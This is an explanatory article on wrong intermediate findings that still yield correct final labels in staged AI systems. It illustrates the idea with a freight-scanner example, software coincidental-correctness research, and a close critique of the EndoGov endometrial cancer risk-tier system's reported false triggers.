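# False triggers that give the correct label by coincidence in safety-critical AI

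## What does it mean for a wrong trigger to give the right label?

Many AI systems in medicine, transport and other safety-critical work reach a decision in stages. An early stage examines raw data, such as a tissue image or a camera frame, and outputs a finding. A later stage combines the finding with other facts to make a decision, often by applying a fixed rule. Sometimes the finding is wrong but the decision is still right, because the rules give the same decision for the false finding as for the true one. Such a decision is a *coincidentally correct label*, and anyone who checks only the final decision will count it as a success.

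### A decision made in stages

Take an invented freight depot. A scanner looks for lithium batteries, which can catch fire in an aircraft's hold, and a short set of rules then decides how each parcel travels:

- If the scanner finds a battery, the parcel goes by road.
- If the scanner finds no battery and the parcel weighs more than 30 kilograms, it goes by road.
- Every other parcel goes by air.

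The scanner's finding, "battery" or "no battery", is an *intermediate output*, which an early stage produces and a later stage uses. The *final label* is the whole system's decision, here "road" or "air". The *rule table* is the fixed set of rules that maps intermediate outputs and other facts, such as weight, to final labels. A *trigger* is an intermediate output that activates a fixed rule and so determines the final label. "Battery" is a trigger because once the scanner outputs it, the parcel's weight no longer matters. "No battery" is not a trigger, since the decision still depends on weight.

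To score a staged system, an inspector needs a *reference label* for each stage, which is the answer to compare that stage's output with. For the scanner, the inspector opens the parcel and looks. For the final label, the inspector works out how the parcel should have travelled, given its actual contents. Medical researchers call this a "reference standard" or "gold standard", the terms used in EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015). A reference label can itself be wrong. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI models, lists imperfect tests, incomplete follow-up and disagreement between raters among the reasons. An apparent error in an early stage may therefore be an error in the reference label.

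The scanner can make two kinds of error. A *false-positive trigger*, or *false trigger*, occurs when it outputs "battery" for a parcel that contains none. A *missed trigger* occurs when it outputs "no battery" for a parcel that contains one.

Now suppose the scanner mistakes a steel flask for a battery in a 35-kilogram parcel. The battery rule fires and the parcel goes by road. A perfect scanner would have found no battery, but the weight rule would then have applied and the parcel would have gone by road anyway. If the same flask were in a 2-kilogram parcel, the same mistake would send the parcel by road when it should have gone by air. The mistake is harmless in the first case only because of the parcel's weight, which the scanner does not measure.

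### Four combinations of finding and label

Each stage can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| | Final label right | Final label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Intermediate output right** | Correct throughout: the scanner finds a real battery and the parcel goes by road | Later error: the scanner finds a real battery, but a software fault skips the battery rule and the parcel goes by air |
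| **Intermediate output wrong** | Coincidentally correct label: the scanner takes a flask for a battery in a 35 kg parcel, which goes by road, as it should | Error carried through: the scanner takes a flask for a battery in a 2 kg parcel, which goes by road instead of by air |

The lower-left cell contains false triggers with correct labels, along with missed triggers that do no damage, such as a real battery that the scanner overlooks in a 35-kilogram parcel.

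Software testers have an older name for the lower-left cell, *coincidental correctness*, and they distinguish two forms of it. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) sets out three conditions that must hold in sequence before a fault in a program causes a visible failure. The program must reach the faulty code, its internal state must become wrong there, and the wrong state must carry through to the output. If none of these holds, the test passes legitimately. In the *weak* form of coincidental correctness, the program runs the faulty code but its state stays correct, while in the *strong* form the state becomes wrong but the output is still right.

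One of their examples is a small program that should return the middle one of three numbers. One line stores the second number where it should store the first. Given 3, 3 and 5, the program runs the faulty line but still returns the correct answer, because the first two numbers are equal. Given 2, 1 and 3, the same line produces 1 instead of 2. The successful run is coincidental correctness of the weak kind, since no wrong value arose.

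A coincidentally correct label corresponds to the strong form of coincidental correctness, with the wrong intermediate output as the wrong internal state. The weak form corresponds to a scanner with a damaged sensor that still gives the right finding for a particular parcel. That parcel belongs in the upper-left cell, so even a case that is correct throughout does not prove the equipment sound. Abou Assi and colleagues object to coincidental correctness mainly because it makes programs look more reliable than they are. The defect remains and may surface later, after someone changes an unrelated part of the code.

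### Why label accuracy cannot separate them

*Label accuracy* is the share of final labels that match their reference labels. As a made-up example, suppose two depots each process 1,000 parcels and inspectors open every one.

| | Depot A | Depot B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding right, label right | 940 | 800 |
| Finding wrong, label right | 10 | 150 |
| Finding right, label wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Finding wrong, label wrong | 40 | 40 |
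| Label accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the findings | 95% | 81% |

If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four counts from top to bottom, label accuracy is (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). Only the sum of *a* and *b* matters, so parcels can move from one to the other without changing the result. Depot A and Depot B have the same label accuracy, even though 150 of Depot B's 950 correct labels are coincidental, compared with 10 of Depot A's.

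Scoring the findings as well as the labels reveals the problem at Depot B, but it does not show how many labels were right by coincidence. Depot A has 50 wrong findings and 50 wrong labels. These might concern the same 50 parcels, in which case no label was right by coincidence, or 100 different parcels, in which case all 50 wrong findings led to right labels. Depot A scores 95% on both measures either way. To count the coincidences, the inspectors have to check each parcel's finding and label together.

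Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used this kind of paired scoring on written reasoning. Three AI models produced 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions, in numbered steps, and the researchers labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. They found 130 solutions with a correct answer and no error, 24 with a correct answer and an error in the steps, and 83 with a wrong answer, all of which had at least one false step. A marker who looked only at answers would pass 154 solutions (65%), while one who also required sound steps would pass 130 (55%).

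The 24 solutions closely resemble the case of the depot's 35-kilogram parcel, but some may not match it exactly. Strictly, a label is coincidentally correct only if it depends on the wrong intermediate output. Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false step whether or not the answer depended on it, so some of these solutions may contain an error that the rest of the argument never used. Their work also indicates how much harder it is to get reference labels for steps than for answers. They had two independent sets of labels, one from physicists and one from a debate between AI models. On the solutions that both sets covered, they agreed about the final answer in 95.6% of cases, but about whether the reasoning contained an error in only 79.3%.

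*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations of clinical AI score final diagnoses, so medical results usually combine the two kinds of case that the depot table lists separately in its first two rows.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse with it

A *false positive in the final label* is an error in the decision, such as when the depot sends a parcel by road that should have flown, or a screening system labels a healthy person as ill. A false trigger is an error one stage earlier, and it may or may not lead to a false positive. Studies of medical tests usually sort results into true and false positives and negatives by comparing them with a single reference standard. If "road" counts as the positive result, the 35-kilogram parcel with the flask is a true positive under this scheme, which is correct about the label but doesn't record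 the flask.

When a false trigger gives the correct label by coincidence, the later stage correctly applies its rule to a wrong finding. A *lucky guess* involves no such finding or rule, as when a clerk tosses a coin and happens to send a parcel the right way. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) draws a similar distinction in its marking scheme for mathematical solutions. Its example of "numerical coincidence" is a solver who writes down the wrong list of numbers, whose squares add up to the same total as those of the right list, so the correct answer follows from the wrong list. Its example of "miracle steps" is a solver whose faulty equation yields −827 but who writes 73, the correct answer, on the next line. Because that answer does not follow from the work, the case is closer to a guess or a remembered answer than to a false trigger.

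A *correct label with a badly worded explanation* is a fault of presentation. The scanner detects a real battery and the parcel goes by road, but the reason printed on the slip is too badly worded to follow. Rewriting the slip would fix the problem. Rewording can't fix a false trigger, because there is no battery in the parcel. The slip can be clear and even accurate about the system, since the parcel did go by road because the scanner output "battery", but it is still wrong about the parcel.

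*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same thing in a self-driving car. The car's neural network turns camera images into concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a logical rule makes the car stop if either is present. A network that registers a pedestrian as a red light still stops the car correctly, but the system's explanation for stopping will cite a red light that is not there. Marconato and colleagues point out that accuracy on the stop-or-go decision cannot reveal the confusion, because both concepts lead to the same decision.

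### Endometrial cancer: four subtypes and four risk tiers

Endometrial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the uterus, is a medical case in which all of these parts appear. Pathologists sort these tumours into four molecular subtypes according to what has gone wrong in their cells. The prognoses below, and each subtype's share of tumours, are from *New Pathological and Clinical Insights in Endometrial Cancer* (Santoro, Angelico and colleagues, 2021). The shares originally come from a 2013 analysis of 373 tumours by The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American research programme. The clinical subtypes closely approximate the four groups in that analysis.

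| Subtype | What defines it | Share | Prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLEmut | A mutation in *POLE*, a gene for part of the machinery that copies DNA | 7% | Excellent |
| MMRd | Loss of mismatch repair, which corrects errors in copied DNA | 28% | Intermediate |
| p53abn | An abnormal form of p53, a protein that normally holds back damaged cells | 26% | Poor |
| NSMP ("no specific molecular profile") | None of the other three findings | 39% | Intermediate, but varied |

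Laboratories detect a *POLE* mutation by sequencing DNA, and they usually look for mismatch repair deficiency and abnormal p53 by staining tissue with antibodies. When a tumour has more than one of these abnormalities, Concin, Matias-Guiu and colleagues (2025), in *ESGO–ESTRO–ESP guidelines for the management of patients with endometrial carcinoma*, classify it by *POLE* mutation first, then mismatch repair deficiency, then abnormal p53. A tumour is NSMP only if all three tests are negative, so a single false positive is enough to move an NSMP tumour into another subtype.

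Doctors combine the subtype with other facts, such as how far the tumour has spread and how abnormal its cells look, to place the patient in a *risk tier*. ESGO's *Management of Patients with Endometrial Carcinoma* (2026), a pocket edition of the current European guideline, defines the tiers by the estimated chance that the cancer will return within five years. That chance is below 8% in the low tier, 8–14% in the intermediate tier, 15–24% in the high-intermediate tier and 25% or more in the high tier. The guideline puts a few combinations with scarce data in a separate "uncertain" group. Gierulska, Orzelska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Refining the TCGA Framework* that the tier guides treatment after surgery, with recommendations ranging from no further treatment in the low tier to radiotherapy with chemotherapy in the high tier.

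In terms of the depot example, the subtype is the intermediate output and the tier is the final label. Different subtypes can lead to the same tier. Under the ESGO guideline, a stage III tumour, one that has spread locally or regionally beyond the uterus, belongs in the high tier whether its subtype is MMRd, NSMP or p53abn. A laboratory or an AI system that mistook a stage III NSMP tumour for p53abn would therefore still assign the correct tier. In *EndoGov*, Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that assigns risk tiers in steps like these, and they report twelve false triggers that all ended in the correct tier.

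## What happened in the cancer system where twelve false triggers gave correct labels?

Earlier models blend tissue images, molecular data and clinical records into a single prediction, which can break a guideline rule that ought to override all other evidence. Dai and colleagues built EndoGov to fix this. One patient in their data had aggressive-looking tumour cells but also a *POLE* mutation, which calls for the low tier. A conventional model placed her in the high tier, while EndoGov applied the *POLE* rule and placed her in the low tier.

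### How EndoGov chooses a risk tier

The design keeps the gathering of evidence apart from the decision. Dai and colleagues summarise it in a formula:

D(x) = G(P(x), R)

Here *x* is the patient's data, *P* is a first stage that turns the data into short structured reports, *R* is the rule table, and *G* is a second stage that applies the rules to the reports. *D(x)* is the resulting risk tier. (Dai and colleagues call the two stages "Tier 1" and "Tier 2", which are unrelated to the risk tiers.) The second stage receives *P(x)* but not *x*, so it cannot check a report against the tissue or the DNA.

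The first stage consists of three programs, which Dai and colleagues call agents. A pathology agent compares the tissue image with typical examples of six tumour types, and its best match was right for 82% of patients. A clinical agent summarises facts such as age and cancer stage. A molecular agent reports the subtype, which is the intermediate output that matters most here, and can find it in two ways.

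The *DNA route* applies when the patient's record already contains test results for *POLE*, mismatch repair and p53. The agent checks them in the same order as the European (ESGO) guideline: POLEmut, MMRd, p53abn and, if none of these is present, NSMP. ESGO uses this order because it classifies a tumour with several abnormalities by its "genomic driver", the defect that drives the disease.

The *RNA route* is a fallback for records without those results. RNA shows which genes are active in the tumour, and an AI model called scGPT converts this activity into a list of numbers. The agent compares the list with the average for each subtype and picks the subtype with the closest match. This evidence is indirect because a *POLE* mutation is a change in DNA, and RNA can show only its effects.

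The second stage looks for matching rules. If a *hard* rule matches, it sets the tier without using a language model. Otherwise the patient's case follows the *soft path*, where the system checks a further set of rules and, in unclear cases, uses a language model to weigh the evidence against passages from the guidelines. The main version used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Finally, a *validator* determines which tier the rules require and corrects the label if it differs.

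### The rule table

Dai and colleagues compiled twelve rules from two guidelines, published by the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) in 2022 and by ESGO and its partner societies in 2021. One researcher translated the guideline entries into rules and a second checked them. No panel of clinicians has yet validated the rules.

In the table below, stage I means a tumour confined to the body of the uterus. Stage IA tumours have grown through less than half of the muscle wall, and stage IB tumours have grown further. Stage II tumours have reached the cervix, and stage III and IV tumours have spread beyond the uterus. Grade runs from 1 to 3 and measures how abnormal the cells look. "Endometrioid" is the most common tumour type.

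| Priority | Path | Condition | Tier | Patients decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard | POLEmut | Low | 49 |
| 2 | Hard | p53abn | High | 166 |
| 2 | Hard | p53abn, stage IA, no growth into the muscle wall | High-intermediate | None listed |
| 3 | Hard | MMRd, stage II or above | High-intermediate | None listed |
| 4 | Hard | Stage III or above, any subtype | High | 54 |
| 4 | Hard | Serous, clear-cell or undifferentiated tumour type | High | 5 |
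| 4 | Hard | Stage IVB, any subtype | High | 5 |
| 10 | Soft | NSMP, stage IA, endometrioid, grade 1–2 | Low | 262 on the whole soft path |
| 10 | Soft | NSMP, stage IB or grade 3 | Intermediate | |
| 10 | Soft | MMRd, stage IA or IB | Intermediate | |
| 10 | Soft | MMRd with cancer cells in vessels or deep muscle invasion | High-intermediate | |
| 10 | Soft | No other rule matches | Language model decides | |

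When several hard rules match, the one with the lowest priority number applies. For example, a stage III p53abn tumour matches both the p53abn rule and the stage III rule, and the p53abn rule applies. The exception for tumours that have not grown into the muscle takes precedence over the general p53abn rule.

Several entries in EndoGov's table differ from one of the guidelines they are based on. ESGO's *Endometrial Cancer Pocket Guidelines* (2021) classifies POLEmut tumours as low risk only at stages I and II, because data on later stages are too scarce. It classifies p53abn tumours that have not grown into the muscle as intermediate risk, one tier below EndoGov's entry. It also classifies stage III MMRd tumours as high risk, but EndoGov's MMRd rule, read literally, would override its stage III rule and place them one tier lower. The patient counts show no one under that MMRd rule, so the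 running system may have classified these patients differently from the printed table.

### Accuracy on 541 patients

The main test used 541 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). EndoGov assigned the correct tier to 94.3% of them, compared with 90.4% for the best conventional model tested. Without the language model and the guideline passages, the fixed rules reached 80.0%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the source of the subtype. The system was right for 98.6% of 365 patients on the DNA route (5 errors) and 85.2% of 176 patients on the RNA route (26 errors). Of those 26 errors, 22 were NSMP patients who received the wrong tier on the soft path. Sixteen of the 22 were low-risk patients whom the system placed in too high a tier.

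### The twelve false triggers

According to the reference labels, 188 of the 541 patients had NSMP tumours. The system labelled eight of these tumours p53abn, three MMRd and one POLEmut. Dai and colleagues count all twelve as false-positive triggers, although under their rules MMRd determines the tier without further evidence only at stage II or above.

The paper's discussion section reports that all twelve patients still received the correct final tier because the false subtype "happens to align with the true risk tier". It calls this a coincidence and warns against extrapolating from it. For example, an NSMP patient whose risk was really low would be over-treated if the system gave a false p53abn finding.

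The patient counts in the rule table fit this account. The cohort contained 158 patients with real p53abn tumours, but the p53abn rule decided 166 cases, eight more. It also contained 48 patients with real POLEmut tumours, and the *POLE* rule decided 49 cases. The surplus exactly matches the number of false findings, which suggests that the rules treated false findings like true ones.

The p53abn rule puts patients in the high tier, so those eight labels can be correct only if the patients belonged there for another reason, such as advanced stage or an aggressive tumour type. The patient with the false POLEmut finding must have belonged in the low tier anyway. The paper does not give the stage or tumour type of any of the twelve, so readers cannot check each case.

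One robustness test shows that the rest of the evidence offers little protection against a false mutation finding. Dai and colleagues inserted contradictory reports of aggressive-looking tissue for all 48 POLEmut patients, and no predictions changed. This is the intended behaviour when the mutation is real, but if the mutation finding is false, the same rule will override true signs of danger.

A doctor reading the system's records would also have trouble spotting the mistake. Three gynaecological oncologists reviewed 20 sample cases and gave the hard rules for *POLE* and p53 the top score for trustworthiness, because each record named the rule and the guideline clause behind it. A false trigger produces a record with the same rule and clause as a correct one, and the same confidence score of 1.0, which the system gives to every hard-path decision. The record does state whether the subtype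 came from DNA or RNA, which two of the oncologists singled out as useful.

### Conflicting accounts of the same twelve patients

In the results section, Dai and colleagues report that 11 of the 12 patients received the correct tier, and they take this as a sign that the validation step partly "buffers" errors from the first stage. In the discussion, they instead report 12 of 12 and call it coincidence. The paper has no patient-level list to show which count is correct.

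The system's design makes coincidence the more likely of the two explanations. The validator works out the required tier from the same reports that the rules use. Given a false p53abn finding, it would require the high tier and change any other label to match. Dai and colleagues state elsewhere that the validator cannot repair incorrect evidence. It intercepted all 26 faulty inputs in a stress test, but those were contradictory rules and decisions, missing fields, abnormal combinations and boundary-stage cases, whereas a plausible but false subtype creates no contradiction to detect.

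The paper is also inconsistent about which route produced the errors. In one passage, Dai and colleagues attribute all twelve to the RNA route and say it correctly identified 176 of 188 NSMP patients, but only 176 patients of any kind took that route. In the same passage, they place twelve patients without a trigger subtype on the DNA route, because those patients' records contained direct test results. The reported error rates also suggest that the errors came from the DNA route. Its specificities, meaning the share of patients without a finding whom the system correctly reports as not having it, are 99.8% for POLEmut, 99.2% for MMRd and 97.9% for p53abn. Across the 541 patients, these percentages correspond to one, three and eight false positives, the same numbers that Dai and colleagues attribute to the RNA route.

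The published figures do not show whether RNA or direct test results caused these errors. If RNA caused them, more DNA testing should help prevent them. If direct test results caused them, the fault lies either in the route that the paper presents as the reliable one or in the reference labels.

Dai and colleagues also attribute all 26 wrong tiers on the RNA route to confusion between p53abn and NSMP, but at most one could have come from it. In their breakdown by route, only eight tumours have that confusion, all falsely classified as p53abn, and at least seven of those patients received the correct tier.

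Some of the disagreement may arise because the paper uses more than one set of reference labels. It includes a breakdown by route for all 541 patients and a separate audit of the molecular agent, and the audit used its own set.

| | Breakdown by route | Separate audit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a wrong subtype | 12 of 541 | 32 of 529 |
| Missed POLEmut or p53abn triggers | 0 of 206 | 11 of 212 |
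| False POLEmut or p53abn triggers | 9 | 8 |

The label sets differ: one contains 48 POLEmut patients and another, for nearly the same cohort, contains only 35. This difference does not explain why the audit covers 212 POLEmut or p53abn patients, more than either set contains. The total of twelve false triggers therefore holds for one set of reference labels. Another set yields 32 wrong subtypes, and there is no full account of the tiers those patients received.

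### Missed triggers that did no damage

The separate audit also found missed triggers, where the system failed to detect a subtype that was present. The system detected the subtype in 201 of the audit's 212 patients with POLEmut or p53abn tumours and placed all 201 in the correct tier. It missed the subtype in the other 11, six of whom still received the correct tier.

Dai and colleagues describe the six as "recovered" by the soft path, where other facts led to the same tier, much as weight did for the depot's overlooked battery. But those facts are not always independent of the missed one, because p53abn tumours tend to be aggressive in several ways.

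*AI-based histopathology image analysis reveals a distinct subset of endometrial cancers* (Darbandsari, Farahani and colleagues, 2024) describes a Canadian cohort in which 76% of p53abn tumours were non-endometrioid and 47% had reached stage III or IV. Among NSMP tumours, the shares were 10% and 12%. A system that misses a p53abn tumour therefore still has a fair chance of placing the patient in the high tier because of her stage or tumour type. A system that falsely reports p53abn for an ordinary NSMP tumour is less likely to give the correct label by coincidence, because most such patients do not belong in the high tier.

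### A comparison with 39 other patients

The same study allows a rough check of the twelve-for-twelve result. Darbandsari and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell p53abn from NSMP tumours on ordinary stained slides. In the Canadian cohort it labelled 39 NSMP tumours as p53abn, about a fifth of the NSMP total. The researchers then used the 2021 European guideline to work out what each patient's risk group would be if doctors treated the tumour as p53abn.

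The risk group stayed the same for 20 patients, of whom 18 were already high risk and two were intermediate. It rose to high for the other 19, of whom two had been low, seven intermediate and ten high-intermediate. Replacing NSMP with p53abn therefore left the label unchanged in about half the cases, compared with at least seven of the eight cases in which EndoGov falsely found p53abn.

The 39 patients had tumours of higher grade and later stage than other NSMP patients, so they were more likely to be in the high group already. In a random selection of NSMP patients, the swap would probably change more labels.

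Some of the classifier's apparent errors may also have been correct. When the researchers sequenced the tumours, eight of the 39 had mutations in *TP53*, the gene for p53, that the standard staining test had missed. Even without those eight, the group did worse than other NSMP patients. A "false" p53abn finding can therefore contain real information about risk, and in a few cases the reference label is wrong. Without details of EndoGov's twelve patients, nobody can tell whether the same is true of them.

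### The second cohort: 95 patients

Dai and colleagues also tested EndoGov, without any retraining, on 95 patients from another American collection, the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC). The conventional models fell to between 21% and 31% accuracy, while EndoGov classified 80 of the 95 patients correctly, or 84.2%. The comparison somewhat favors EndoGov because it relied mainly on structured records, which transfer between hospitals more easily than the numerical features the conventional models needed.

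The system gave the wrong subtype for 20 patients, and this time only five of them received the right tier. The other 15 received the wrong tier, and no one else in the cohort did.

| Subtype errors | Patients | Tier still right | Tier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False triggers, TCGA (discussion section) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| False triggers, TCGA (results section) | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Missed triggers, TCGA | 11 | 6 | 5 |
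| Wrong subtypes, CPTAC | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Fourteen of the 15 errors rated high-risk patients' risk too low. The system recognised 13 of the 27 high-risk patients in the cohort. The other 14 could have missed out on radiotherapy and chemotherapy if doctors had followed its output. It classified all 51 low-risk patients correctly.

The wrong tiers in the CPTAC cohort came from the opposite error to most of the TCGA false triggers, so these figures are not a failed repeat of the twelve-for-twelve result. The TCGA false triggers were mostly NSMP tumours that the system labelled p53abn, whereas all 15 wrong tiers in CPTAC belonged to patients with p53abn tumours that it labelled NSMP. These 15 cases are missed triggers, so they are best compared with the 11 missed triggers in the TCGA audit, six of which did no damage. The CPTAC results show that a wrong subtype often leads to a wrong tier, but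 they don't test what a false p53abn finding does to a low-risk patient.

The rules also could not help, because there was no trigger. The p53abn rule works only if the first stage reports p53abn, but these tumours had entered the second stage as NSMP, so the validator had no p53abn finding to act on. Dai and colleagues suggest adding the standard p53 staining test as a cheap check before the system accepts an NSMP result based on RNA alone.

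### What "correct" means in these cohorts

The reference tiers for the CPTAC patients come from the same ESMO and ESGO tables as EndoGov's rules, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test partly circular. If the system has the right subtype and stage, it applies much the same rule to the same facts as whoever produced the reference label, so the two will almost inevitably agree. All 75 CPTAC patients with a correct subtype received the tier that matched their reference label. This shows that the software follows the guideline faithfully, but it cannot show that the guideline, or the researchers' translation of it, puts patients in the tier that matches their real risk.

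The TCGA tiers seem to have a similar origin, since Dai and colleagues call them "ESMO-style" and refer to a "guideline mapping" of the cohort. If so, the correct tier for each of the twelve patients with false triggers is the one the guideline gives to an NSMP tumour with that patient's other features.

At least one of these reference tiers looks doubtful. Dai and colleagues present one patient as an example of good reasoning on the soft path. The patient had a stage IB, grade 2 NSMP tumour with no cancer cells in the vessels, and the system assigned the high-intermediate tier, which they consider correct. ESGO's 2021 table puts an endometrioid tumour with those features in the intermediate tier, and so does EndoGov's own soft rule for stage IB. The conventional model that they criticise in the example had also predicted intermediate.

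Changes in guidelines can also create or remove a coincidence. One example is a grade 3 endometrioid NSMP tumour that has grown a little way into the muscle, with no cancer cells in the vessels. Under the 2021 table, the patient was at intermediate risk, so a false p53abn finding would have wrongly moved her to a higher tier. The current ESGO guideline splits NSMP tumours by grade and by whether they have oestrogen receptors. It places this tumour in the high-risk tier, as it does a p53abn tumour of the same extent, so the same error would now give the correct label.

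Survival data provide a check independent of the guidelines. Among 537 TCGA patients with follow-up records, 90 died, and the death rate in EndoGov's high tier was about seven times that in its low tier (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 18.3). The tiers therefore track risk across large groups, but this comparison is too coarse to show whether the twelve patients were in the right tiers. Independent clinicians would have to assign reference tiers to establish that, and Dai and colleagues have begun working with two more clinical centres to obtain such labels.

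## How can a wrong intermediate output lead to the right label?

A wrong finding can lead to the right label because several findings share that label, another fact about the case leads to it anyway, a second error cancels the first, or the system favours caution. EndoGov's rule table contains examples of the first three, and the freight depot example can illustrate the fourth.

### Four ways to hide an error

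Rule tables often give the same label for different findings. For example, a patient might have an endometrioid NSMP tumour at stage IA and grade 3, with no cancer cells in the vessels. EndoGov's rule for grade 3 NSMP tumours puts this patient in the intermediate tier. If the molecular agent wrongly reports MMRd, the rule for stage I MMRd tumours applies instead, and it also gives the intermediate tier.

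When the system mistakes a stage III NSMP tumour for p53abn, the false finding overrides the stage rule, but the label is still correct because both put the patient in the high tier. A false POLEmut finding in the same tumour would produce the wrong label, because the *POLE* rule outranks the stage rule and gives the low tier.

The order of the rules can also make an error irrelevant. If a tumour has a real *POLE* mutation and a false p53 result, the system classifies it as POLEmut and never uses the p53 result. The low tier is then correct for the right reason, so the label is not strictly correct by coincidence, although the false result remains in the patient's record.

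Two errors can cancel each other out. Suppose an endometrioid NSMP tumour is grade 2 and stage IB, again with no cancer cells in the vessels, so the correct tier is intermediate. The system could make either or both of two mistakes:

| What the system gets wrong | What the rules receive | Resulting tier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | NSMP, stage IB | Intermediate (correct) |
| Depth of invasion only | NSMP, stage IA | Low |
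| Subtype only | MMRd, stage IB | High-intermediate |
| Both | MMRd, stage IA | Intermediate (correct) |

In the third row, two rules of equal priority apply. One puts stage I MMRd tumours in the intermediate tier, and the other puts MMRd tumours with deep muscle invasion in the high-intermediate tier. EndoGov settles such ties by choosing the higher tier. In the last row, correcting only one of the two mistakes would change the label from right to wrong.

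Dai and colleagues chose this tie-breaking rule because they prefer over-treatment to missing a high-risk patient. A cautious default like this can make up for some missed triggers, but it also makes the system act on more false ones. Suppose the depot's scanner views each parcel from above and from the side, and a parcel goes by road if the two findings differ. A 2-kilogram parcel contains a battery that the scanner detects from above but misses from the side. The findings differ, so the parcel correctly goes by road. If the parcel instead contained a steel flask that looked like a battery only from above, the same default would wrongly keep it off the aircraft.

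### Which false findings leave the tier unchanged?

The table below applies EndoGov's published rules by hand to six kinds of NSMP tumour, all without cancer cells in the vessels. Dai and colleagues did not report these entries or test them on patients.

| True NSMP tumour | Correct tier | Tier after false POLEmut | Tier after false MMRd | Tier after false p53abn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage IA, endometrioid, grade 1–2, no muscle invasion | Low | Unchanged | Intermediate | High-intermediate |
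| Stage IA, endometrioid, grade 1–2, some muscle invasion | Low | Unchanged | Intermediate | High |
| Stage IA, endometrioid, grade 3, some muscle invasion | Intermediate | Low | Unchanged | High |
| Stage IB, endometrioid, any grade | Intermediate | Low | High-intermediate | High |
| Stage I, serous, clear-cell or undifferentiated, some muscle invasion | High | Low | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Stage III or IV, any type | High | Low | High-intermediate (but see below) | Unchanged |

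Stage II is missing because no fixed rule covers low-grade NSMP tumours at that stage, so the language model decides.

A false POLEmut finding is harmless only if the patient belongs in the low tier, and a false p53abn finding only if she belongs in the high tier. For every patient in the table, at least one of these errors would lead to the wrong tier. The number of "unchanged" entries doesn't measure how likely a false finding is to be harmless, because some rows describe far more patients than others.

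The entry for a false MMRd finding at stage III or IV follows the printed MMRd rule, which the running software may not have applied. The cohort contained 147 patients with MMRd tumours, but only 119 MMRd cases took the soft path, so at least 28 must have matched a hard rule. The paper lists none of them under the hard MMRd rule, so the stage and tumour-type rules, which give the high tier, must have decided those cases. A false MMRd finding at stage III therefore probably left the tier unchanged in the running software.

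If the three patients with false MMRd findings were placed in the correct tiers, they probably had a grade 3 tumour, an aggressive tumour type or an advanced stage. The false finding would have moved an ordinary low-grade stage IA tumour up a tier.

### The same effect in ordinary software

Software testers call the three conditions for a visible failure *reachability*, *infection* and *propagation*. Weak coincidental correctness meets only the first. The false p53abn finding in a stage III patient meets the first two but not the third, so it is an example of strong coincidental correctness.

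Abou Assi and colleagues explain the strong kind as a loss of information between the fault and the output. They use Voas and Miller's *domain-to-range ratio*, which is the number of possible inputs to a piece of code divided by the number of possible outputs. In one of their examples, the input is a whole number from 1 to 5 and the output has two possible values, so the ratio is 5/2 = 2.5. The inputs 3, 4 and 5 all produce the output 1. If the input should be 3 but a fault makes it 4, the output is still right.

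The same ratio applies to EndoGov's rules. For a low-grade endometrioid tumour at stage IA with some muscle invasion, the four subtypes lead to three tiers, a ratio of 1.33. For a stage I serous tumour with muscle invasion, the same subtypes lead to only two tiers, a ratio of 2. The higher the ratio, the more subtype errors can still result in the correct tier.

To find out how common coincidental correctness is, Abou Assi and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of 395 real defects from six Java libraries, each with its fix. For every defect they added two checks to the program. One recorded whether a test reached the faulty code, and the other recorded whether the state became wrong there. They then ran the libraries' own tests:

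| Result | All six libraries | Ratio to failing tests | Ratio without the Closure library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | 930 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong coincidental correctness | 35,466 | 38.1 | 7.2 |
| Weak coincidental correctness | 56,274 | 60.5 | 8.3 |

When the state became wrong, a test either failed or still gave the right output, which is called strong coincidental correctness. The output was right in 97% of these tests, or about 88% without Closure, a large library that supplied most of the tests.

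These percentages do not carry over to AI systems. They probably overstate the effect even for software, because developers tend to quickly fix the defects their existing tests reveal, leaving the ones those tests miss. The rate also varies greatly from fault to fault. An earlier study by members of the same group, covering 148 program versions with mostly artificial faults, found no strong coincidental correctness in 41 versions, while in one version it accounted for 3,133 of 3,155 tests.

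Coincidental correctness was more common in tests that ran large parts of a program than in tests of small parts. In a large test, a wrong value usually passes through more steps, such as conditions and remainder calculations, and any of them can remove the error. In a smaller experiment with two other programs, every hidden error disappeared only after the faulty function had finished, so a check at the end of that function would have caught it. By the same logic, checking EndoGov's subtypes directly will reveal errors that a check of its tiers misses.

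### How hidden errors mislead the search for a fault

Coincidental correctness also makes faults harder to locate. Many debugging tools compare the lines that failing tests run with the lines that passing tests run, and treat a line as suspicious if it appears mostly in failing tests. One such measure, Tarantula, can be written as:

suspicion = *f* / (*f* + *p*)

Here *f* is the share of failing tests that run the line and *p* is the share of passing tests that run it.

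In the faulty program for finding the middle of three numbers, one test fails and five pass. The failing test runs the faulty line, so *f* = 1. One of the five passing tests, with inputs 3, 3 and 5, also runs it, so *p* = 0.2 and the suspicion score is 1/1.2 = 0.83. This coincidentally correct result counts as evidence that the faulty line is sound. Without it, *p* would be 0 and the score would be 1.

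Such tests can also displace the ones that reveal a fault. Developers often shorten a set of tests by keeping only enough to run every line that the full set runs. In the same example, either of two sets of four tests would be enough, but only one includes the failing test, so a developer who kept the other would see no failures.

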